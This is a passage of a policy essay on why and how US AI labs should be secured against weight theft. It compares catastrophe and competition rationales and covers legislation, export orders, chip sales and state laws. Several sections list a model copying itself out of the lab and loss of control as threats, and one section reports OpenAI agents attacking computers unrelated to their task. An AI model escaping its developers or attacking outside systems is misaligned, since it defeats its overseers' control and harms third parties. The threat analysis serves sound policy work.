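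Congress may have made these cuts for practical reasons, not because its case for securing AI labs had changed. A short provision ordering one agency to write advice is easier to fit into a huge defence bill than a study of whether the government should build AI itself. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center also already existed, so section 6601 only had to give it another task.

It is unclear whether the NSA has written the guidance. Congress set no deadline and let the director share it at classified levels, so outsiders might never see it. The agency did publish advice on AI supply chain risks in March 2026. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) describes warnings about poisoned training data and attacks that extract data from a model. The NSA's joint advisory in September dealt with distillation. Neither subject is the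 same as protecting a lab's weights or research from foreign spies.

Other parts of the defence act protect the government's own use of AI rather than protecting labs from theft. Section 1512 covers the security of the Pentagon's AI and requires a report on threats by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 6604 removes DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. These bans reduce the risk that a Chinese model will spy on or mislead American officials.

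### What Congress heard and wanted next

On July 20, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee approved its intelligence bill for fiscal 2027. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The bill would write the NSA's AI security centre into law, give it a larger role, and strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats and safety.

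The next day the committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Former officials said the intelligence agencies should put more resources into protecting AI companies from foreign spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland-security official under George W. Bush, argued that Chinese intelligence officers would now be looking at "frontier model companies" as well as government secrets. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms.

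Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, agreed that counterintelligence had to cover private companies. He also criticised Trump's decision to ease limits on selling advanced chips to China and wanted tougher action against smuggling. Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official, said many states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. The witnesses mainly asked for more effort from government, and Defense One reports no call for binding security rules on the labs.

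Defense One also noted that the White House had told agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme for it. It had set one up for research on quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, with separate orders for the FBI and intelligence agencies.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the same committee a more detailed proposal later that year in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He asked the committee to imagine China using a model stolen from an American lab to knock out US military networks during a crisis over Taiwan. He wanted a "security compact" in which the government would give labs classified intelligence, help with vetting staff and quick support after an attack. In return, labs would meet "serious standards" for access, monitoring and outside suppliers.

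Feith proposed starting with voluntary help for any company whose technology had become strategically important. Stronger duties could follow if the company received secret information, sensitive contracts or other access to government. In 2023, the triggers in Anthropic's policy and Biden's reporting rule had been the harm a model could do to people, or the computing power used as a proxy for it. Under Feith's proposal, a company would qualify because China wanted its technology. A company that made dangerous models but had no dealings with the government might face no binding duties.

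The Senate bill that the Intelligence Committee reported in August includes part of what Feith wanted. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot in which the NSA's AI centre would share threat intelligence with frontier developers. The committee also told the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to set up briefings for AI companies on break-ins, sabotage and attempts to extract models' abilities. Companies could volunteer information in return. The senators had "repeatedly heard" that nobody was properly warning AI companies about foreign spies, nearly two years after Biden's national security adviser had promised the companies timely warnings.

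### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how the choice of reason can affect a decision about security. It assumes that the American lead is eight months, within the 7 to 10 months that The Cipher Brief gave in 2025, and that a theft would erase all of it.

1. Strict security slows American research by 10% for a year.
2. The slowdown costs 10% of 12 months, or 1.2 months of the lead.
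3. If security cuts the chance of a theft by some amount, the expected saving is that amount multiplied by 8 months.
4. The saving exceeds the cost only if the chance falls by more than 1.2 ÷ 8, or 15 percentage points.

Under the competition argument, security that cut the risk of theft from 50% to 30% would be worth the delay, but a cut to 40% would not. With a lead of four months, the reduction needed to justify the delay doubles from 15 to 30 percentage points. If a theft would erase only half the lead, it doubles again.

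| American lead | Required cut in risk if theft erases the whole lead | Required cut in risk if theft erases half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 12 points | 24 points |
| 8 months | 15 points | 30 points |
| 6 months | 20 points | 40 points |
| 4 months | 30 points | 60 points |

By this reasoning, DeepSeek's success weakens the case for expensive security. It suggested that the lead is shorter, so there is less of it to lose, while the delay does as much harm as before.

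The simple formula slightly overstates the threshold. If spies succeed despite the security, they erase the lead, so the delay makes no difference. If a 30% chance of theft remains after the lab improves its security, the delay matters only in the other 70% of cases, and the threshold for an eight-month lead falls from 15 points to 10.5.

Measures that barely slow research pass the test easily. With an eight-month lead, security that slowed research by 1% would have to cut the risk by only 1.5 percentage points. The competition argument is therefore a good reason to adopt joint approval for access to weights, but a much less certain reason to isolate a whole company from the internet. It also explains the appeal of Nevo's proposal that the government develop SL5 tools in advance without making every lab use them immediately.

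Aschenbrenner replied in his essay that even a small lead might decide the outcome, because superintelligence could give whoever built it first a lasting military advantage. If so, a delay matters only if it erases the lead. A country on course to finish four months ahead might still win after losing 1.2 months to security, but it would lose its whole advantage if China stole the final model. The same belief can count against security when the lead is only one month, because the delay would erase it.

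He also replied that a slowdown that hurts one lab benefits the nation if every lab slows down together. This is a stronger argument for a rule that binds every lab than for voluntary help. The United States would still lose 1.2 months to China. But if China would otherwise copy American work almost immediately, as Aschenbrenner believed, security could cut the risk by far more than 30 points.

The catastrophe argument has no threshold tied to the US lead over China. A stolen model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous whether China is eight months behind or four. Someone making this argument has to weigh the drawbacks of security against the chance and scale of mass harm, and might even count slower research as a benefit.

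The two arguments differ most on a complete pause, such as the one Anthropic promised in 2023 if its models got ahead of its security. A three-month pause across all American labs would shorten the American lead by three months. On the competition argument, the pause would be justified only if it cut the risk of theft by more than 37.5 percentage points with an eight-month lead, or 75 points with a four-month lead. On the catastrophe argument, a pause could be justified even if the United States had no rival.

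## Whom would the proposed measures protect?

Proposals for securing AI labs have addressed at least six threats: Chinese state hackers and spies, other states, criminals and terrorists, an insider acting alone, company leaders who misuse their own model, and a model that copies itself out of the lab. The catastrophe argument gives a reason to stop all six. The competition argument gives a strong reason to stop threats that would help China, but little reason to stop the others.

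| Threat | Catastrophe argument | Competition argument | Measures that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers or spies | Some reason, since a disciplined lab might guard the model but could still leak it | The strongest reason | SL5 protection, divided-up research, classified warnings |
| Another state, such as North Korea | Strong, if it wants weapons or would sell the model | Weak, unless the model reaches China | The same technical measures, though sanctions mean little to a country with no American trade to lose |
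| Criminals or terrorists | The strongest reason | Weak, unless they sell to a Chinese developer | SL3 protection |
| An insider acting alone | Strong, if the buyer is dangerous | Strong, if the buyer is Chinese | Joint approval, limits on outgoing data, divided-up research |
| Company leaders misusing their own model | Strong, if the misuse could cause mass harm | Almost none while the company stays ahead | Outside inspection, protection for staff who report misuse |
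| A model copying itself out | Strong | Weak, unless the copy ends up in China | Limits on outgoing data, isolated networks |

Limits on outgoing data help protect against both theft and models escaping. The main federal measures of 2026 would not stop a model from escaping. Blacklisting companies and widening espionage law put pressure on Chinese firms, and classified briefings warn labs about foreign spies.

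Company leaders are the hardest to guard against. Joint approval protects a model from one rogue engineer, but a chief executive could tell two engineers to approve the same request. Someone who fears mass harm therefore has to rely on people outside the company, such as the inspectors in RAND's government-enforced model, or on employees who can report misuse without losing their jobs. Secrecy can make misuse harder to report, because if each employee knows only one part of the research, fewer of them can tell what their leaders are doing with the whole.

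### The order against foreign nationals

Most of the people who lost access to two American AI models because of a US national security order in June 2026 were not suspected of anything. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

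Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending the model.

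The controls lasted 18 days. Lutnick lifted them on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Neither fear of hacking nor fear of losing the lead to China explains the order well. An American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one to hack with Fable, and officials did not need to shut out the British and the Japanese to stay ahead of China.

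The choice of legal tool may explain the focus on nationality better than the reasoning does. American export rules were written for selling goods abroad, and they treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. They therefore sort people by nationality, whatever the danger is. Lutnick's letter of June 30, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports too.

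Customers may face lasting costs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need a way to check the nationality of people who use AI models.

Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argued that the order had shown allies they could lose access to a leading model overnight (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). She expected it to strengthen Europe's wish to build its own AI and to push poorer countries towards models they can download, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. If she is right, the order could weaken the American lead by sending customers to Chinese developers. The order may have strengthened European governments' wish to rely less on American technology, but they were already planning to do so.

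### Foreign-born staff

The June order treated all foreign employees alike, but proposals for vetting mostly concern Chinese nationals, who make up a large part of the field. The think tank MacroPolo classified leading AI researchers by where they took their first degree. Of those working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken it in China and 37% in the United States. Some researchers take their first degree outside their country of nationality, and the count relied on papers at one conference, so the share of Chinese nationals inside frontier labs could be different.

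The Justice Department has singled out China before. In 2018 it began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft that grew to include academics accused of hiding Chinese funding. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Some cases were still open, so the final conviction rate may be higher.

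In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative a month later. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had not found that bias drove the cases. But he accepted that grouping them by country had helped create a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

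Vetting can also flag far more honest employees than spies, because spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, including two spies, and its checks catch 90% of spies but wrongly flag 2% of honest employees. The lab would flag about 40 honest employees and, on average, 1.8 spies.

The lab could check only its 500 Chinese nationals. If both spies were among them, it would catch as many spies as it would by checking everyone, and wrongly flag only about ten people. But those ten would all come from one group, and the lab would miss any spy with another passport. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever honest staff greatly outnumber spies. A wrong flag matters less if it leads to a conversation than if it leads to dismissal.

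Joint approval avoids much of this problem because it applies to everyone and accuses nobody.

### Owners, the government and the public

Company owners gain most clearly from voluntary help. Taxpayers would pay for the classified briefings, the practice attacks and, under Nevo's plan, data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, but private companies would still own the models inside. Police give ordinary companies' property some protection too, but not usually on that scale. The case for spending public money rests on the harm a theft would do to other people. Someone who accepts the catastrophe argument can point to that harm directly, while someone who accepts the competition argument has to show that a company's lead benefits the country as well as its shareholders.

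The US government gains safer AI for its own use and early knowledge of what new models can do. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which labs could voluntarily let officials examine certain models before any other partner saw them. Hurel expected this to benefit large labs too, because a company that works with the government this way has an advantage in winning federal contracts.

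Trump and some of his officials have also favoured buying shares in AI companies, as the government did with the chipmaker Intel. Owning part of a lab would give the government a financial reason to protect it, and possibly less reason to expose its mistakes.

The public at home gains if security keeps a dangerous model away from people who would use it to do harm. It gains less if the danger comes from the lab or the government. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Even perfect security against theft would not have settled that dispute.

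The proposed measures could hurt smaller developers in two ways. Strict standards would cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they would cost OpenAI, which is why Lohn proposed applying them only above a size threshold. Many smaller firms also build on free Chinese models, which some members of Congress want to restrict.

### Whose open models are dangerous?

Open-weight models are a good test of which argument officials rely on, because publishing a model's weights gives away what lab security is meant to protect. American officials have taken three different positions on them since 2024.

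Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to study open models. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions later. It looked at *marginal risk*, the extra danger open models pose compared with closed models and older technology. It considered public safety and international rivalry separately, and did not treat American and foreign models as separate categories.

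They recommended that the government track the risks, including how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, and be ready to act. They also admitted that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model.

In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan supported open models more warmly. It called for America to have leading open models because they could become world standards, which gave them strategic value. The plan left the decision to publish to each developer. This applies the competition argument to publishing, since a widely used American model can add to American influence even if anyone can copy it.

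By November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, were warning against open models made in China. Their investigators had looked at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and at Airbnb and DoorDash, which used Chinese models without paying a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

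The chairmen feared that American companies would come to depend on Chinese models. They wrote that Chinese developers were losing money to win customers and had begun to require some large users to negotiate separate licences. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive roles in critical infrastructure. They also wanted an American open-weight programme. Their staff described companies as choosing between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones in the press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

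The chairmen also made a safety argument unrelated to dependence. An American lab had reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner estimated that removing such a model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cited break-ins at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

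This safety argument applies equally to American open models, because a criminal could strip the safeguards from an equally capable one for about the same money. If the main worry is hacking, the chairmen's American alternative would add to the problem unless it were weaker than Zhipu's model.

They have two possible replies. The first, which follows the marginal-risk reasoning of 2024, is that once Zhipu's model is free to download, an American model of the same ability gives criminals little that they don't already have. The second is that an American developer is less likely to have hidden a back door for Beijing. Both replies are reasonable, but the first also weakens the case for keeping Chinese models out to prevent hacking, since barring American contractors from using a Chinese model would not stop criminals from using it.

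Zhipu was already on the Entity List and still published the model. Sanctions can make a developer's work harder, but they have no effect on weights that are already public.

Other writers have proposed judging models by the danger they pose. An article in Just Security suggested safety tests for all models, whether open or closed, American or foreign, and argued that on the evidence so far no Chinese model would come close to passing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wanted the Commerce Department to assess the risk of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, looking at what the system can do as well as how far behind it is.

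American companies that want cheap models and American companies that sell them have different interests, and both can describe theirs as helping the country compete. In August, CNAS (2026) summarised an argument that Chinese models were pushing out American open-source developers, who would gain from a ban on their competitors. But most of Silicon Valley opposed proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models when officials and members of Congress were considering them in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026).

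### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, and that the US government would take a 25% tariff. A government that mainly wanted to protect its lead over China would be expected to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips.

The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. Officials had presumed they should refuse such sales, but would now consider each one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a seller had to show that the exports would not reduce supplies for American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips.

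By May 11, 2026, officials had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the companies had asked to sell. The figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) and PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, and the Pentagon says both companies have ties to the Chinese military. In September the security agencies accused Alibaba of copying American models on an industrial scale.

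The chip sales work against lab security as well as chip controls. Stolen research methods are most useful to a developer with enough chips to apply them, so each chip sold to a Chinese lab makes anything it might steal more useful. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the theft of a single model could also undermine the chip controls.

Someone who fears terrorists has less reason to oppose chip sales, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. They might still object if the buyers used the chips to train more dangerous models and published them.

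The administration argued, as Nvidia had urged it to, that selling China slightly older chips would discourage Chinese companies from developing their own and keep them dependent on American technology (Caputo and Curi, 2026, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, America protects its lead by making the equipment everyone else needs. This is also an argument about competing with China, but it favors selling chips rather than restricting them.

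The defence depends on China wanting the chips, and Beijing was wary of them. Even before Commerce issued the rule, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had so far been minimal (AsiaOne 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some of the chips in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. It also reports that Chinese-made chips had already taken much of the market.

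Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in its third quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Because shipments stopped, China did not develop the dependence the administration had hoped for, and it gained less computing power than critics had feared.

On November 16 the Commerce Department also issued a rule against Chinese companies using advanced American chips remotely, in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Officials were less united in private. Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, reported that Trump had approved action three times in 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick had stalled it. Lutnick warned that the controls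 would start a trade war. His spokesperson denied part of the account.

Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China wanted Congress to tighten the limits on chip exports. It said it supported one bill to require licences for advanced chips going to countries of concern, and another to tie exports to how many such chips China could make. The committee and the administration agreed that America should stay ahead of China, but not on whether selling it chips would help. Using the competition argument to settle that question requires a judgement about how quickly China could replace the chips it cannot buy.

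### Who decides, and who can see

Hurel's wider criticism is that officials are removing decisions about who may use a model from ordinary politics. Under the June executive order, a classified threshold determines which models officials ask to examine, up to thirty days before release. People outside government cannot tell whether thirty days is the time a security review needs or the time the companies would accept. Hurel contrasted this with the European Union, whose AI Act states publicly when officials may demand information about a model or test it.

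She thought secrecy would also weaken the labs. Without a published standard, each company has to negotiate alone, and one that the government has just called a supply chain risk can't realistically refuse a "voluntary" request. She called this danger "capture", meaning officials could shape what a private company sells without passing a law.

Officials have some reasons for secrecy. Hostile states might learn from a published threshold which abilities most worry American spies, and developers could design models to fall just below it. Emergencies may also leave no time for hearings. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said his department had spent the two weeks of the Fable suspension working with Anthropic to make sure the model had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic got its model back in less than three weeks, which is less time than most lawsuits take.

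Hurel accepted that advanced AI deserves security officials' attention, and Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Both objected to the process. Anthropic wanted a law that made it transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Hurel suggested publishing at least the criteria that trigger a review and the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, and setting formal standards later. The government could do all of this and still keep the details of a particular threat secret. The need for secrecy doesn't justify making a company guess which rule it has broken, or giving a customer in an allied country no way to appeal.

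Public disclosure can depend on one member of Congress, as it did with the chip licences. Officials said they had kept Congress informed about the licences, but the public didn't get the full list until November 19, when Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export law to publish it. By then the approvals were at least six months old.

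## Did the catastrophe argument disappear, or join the China argument?

The catastrophe argument did not disappear. Lawmakers in California, New York and Europe used it to justify requiring companies to protect model weights. It returned to Washington in spring 2026, after Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release to the public. Federal officials responded to that danger while still trying to stay ahead of China. Some writers had already joined the two arguments, saying that a country with a secure lead has time to slow down and make AI safe.

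### The rules that kept the older reason

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed a narrower law, SB 53. Large developers must now publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models from insiders and outsiders. The law is built around *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

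- help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with little human oversight
- a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

A Chinese company that stole the weights and used them only to build a better chatbot would cause none of these harms.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law. The version legislators passed in June required large developers to guard their models against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers, that could lead to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. State lawmakers had a practical reason to argue from catastrophe, because they ordinarily deal with protecting residents from harm, not with relations with China.

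The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. In the safety and security chapter, signatories promise enough protection to keep the risks from leaks and theft acceptable. The main risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Each company chooses which attackers it aims to stop.

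European officials also exempted from the security measures any model less capable than one anybody can already download. This answers the objection that guarding a model is pointless when an equally good one is free. The exemption makes more sense as a way to keep dangerous abilities from people who lack them than as a way to protect a company's lead, because the weights of a weaker model can still reveal trade secrets.

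Anthropic (2026) published the fullest version of this reasoning in June, in a framework for governments. The company argued that safe deployment is not enough if someone can steal or secretly copy the model. It described securing weights as part of the defence against biological weapons, along with testing whether models can help make them. The framework mentions "sophisticated state actors" as possible thieves but does not name China or refer to an American lead.

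Anthropic based its definition of catastrophic risk on SB 53's, but it wanted companies to report more thefts than California does.

| Rule | When a company must report a theft of weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If it results in death or injury | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it | If it shows an increased risk of mass harm | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | If it is a serious security breach | 5 days |
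| Anthropic's framework | Always | 15 days |

Anthropic's version fits the catastrophe argument best. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, so a government that learns of the theft only after someone dies has lost its best chance to prepare.

The company also borrowed from the newer proposals. It wanted developers to test the protection of "algorithmic secrets" as well as weights, and to report distillation attacks to the government and to one another. Companies would have to run a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but the company set no minimum level of security. It listed penalties for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident, and lying. It did not include weak security among its suggested grounds for blocking a model.

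Anthropic made the competition argument in a separate paper, which set out two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. The company wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Like RAND's researchers, Anthropic gave different reasons in different documents.

The state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that members of both parties had drafted a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws. Anthropic opposed any override unless Congress first passed rules at least as strong as the strictest measures in its own framework.

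### How Mythos brought the argument back to Washington

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. The decision unsettled the Trump administration, which had spent a year removing rules. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. That week the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from rapid innovation "without guardrails in a bid to beat China".

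While officials were deciding what to do, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *After Mythos*, an advisory memo by Rosen and Covino. They called the model "one signal in a broader trajectory" and noted reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar hacking abilities. They expected biological risks to follow, and estimated that China was seven to eight months behind and would eventually reach the same level.

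Rosen and Covino used the danger of the new models to explain why the government had to act quickly. To explain why weights need protection, they relied mostly on the competition argument, warning that adversaries could copy American abilities and shorten their own research. But they also mentioned criminals as possible thieves and feared that anyone with the weights could look for weaknesses in systems already in use.

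They proposed three security measures, all of them forms of government help:

1. Agencies would speed up work on technical standards for high-security data centres and on tamper-resistant hardware.
2. Officials and companies would run a small pilot to find out whether strict security is practical, and what it costs, on machines that serve customers.
3. The National Security Agency would extend its existing partnerships with industry to AI developers and to the data centres that hold frontier weights.

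The second measure addresses a problem RAND left open in 2024, when it exempted the copies of models that serve customers from full isolation. Rosen and Covino also wanted government testers to examine models that companies use only internally and to look for signs that people might lose control of them.

The competition argument shortened the government's review of new AI models but did not stop it. On May 21, President Trump was due to sign an order asking companies to give the government up to 90 days to review a new model. He cancelled the ceremony that day, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The order he signed on June 2 cut the review period to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review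 of AI Models*.

In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump declared it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". But none of the instructions that follow directs a lab to secure its weights or an agency to help it do so. The order also omits all three of Rosen and Covino's measures for securing models.

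The danger Trump did address was hacking. He gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of military and civilian government computers and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could find and fix software flaws together. He told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The NSA's director would test how good models are at hacking to decide which ones the voluntary review covers. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus might fall outside the review.

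The order's most specific security provisions cover models after a company hands them over. Government access would be subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Fortune (2026) reported in August that under the resulting framework, which the administration kept private, officials would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit which staff had access. Fortune thought the staff limits might also apply to the company's own employees. If so, a model could be better protected during a review of up to 30 days than in the months before it.

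Trump specified in the order that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later his commerce secretary cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the administration's approach "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" that Congress had never approved.

In September Trump went further with voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" as his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the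 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### A lead that buys time

People who fear both a catastrophe and a Chinese victory can combine the two arguments:

1. Making advanced AI safe takes time, and much of the work can't start until the models exist.
2. A developer with a rival close behind will not take that time.
3. The more careful side therefore needs a lead.
4. Theft would erase the lead.
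5. So securing the labs makes AI safer, even against a thief who would never misuse the model.

The fifth step changes how the two reasons relate. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, security prevented catastrophe directly by keeping a dangerous model away from dangerous people. Here the link is indirect, so that even theft by a careful Chinese state lab becomes a safety problem, because the American lab would then feel it had to hurry.

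Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024. He wrote that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" part of it, if necessary, to get safety right, for example by working more on controlling AI during the period of fastest progress. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei had told senators something similar in 2023. In early 2025, when ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, asked how he could fear a race and still support chip controls, he replied that the two "aren't really opposed". He worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched.

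*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, combined the two concerns in a different way. Its writers were Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They opposed one country racing to a monopoly on superintelligence. They predicted that rivals would sabotage any such project by hacking it or even attacking its data centres, and called the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. They hoped the threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack.

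Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still wanted labs to protect their weights, mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors. They thought the United States and China had a shared interest in this, as the nuclear powers have in guarding uranium. But their plan fits poorly with SL5, RAND's highest security level, because a lab that could withstand the best state hackers would also be much harder to sabotage. A rival would then lose one of its milder ways of holding the lab back.

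It is unclear whether the threat of sabotage would work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that cyberattacks alone could stop a rival's programme. They found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, but thought one might take the risk if the other's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

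By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought a lead was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason, he said, was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

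He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei hoped that slowing down might yield "even an extra year or two" for safety research. Together, his essay and Rosen and Covino's memo show the main weakness of the argument that a lead over China would give America time for this work. If China is seven to eight months behind, America could use up its whole lead and still have less time than Amodei hoped for. The rest would have to come from China slowing down too, or from an advantage that isn't measured in time.

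In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack argued that America's real edge is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. He reasoned that as AI takes over more research, whoever has more chips can run more artificial researchers, so America could slow down and still speed up again faster than China. He also considered what would happen if China pooled its computers and American companies did not, or if export controls failed.

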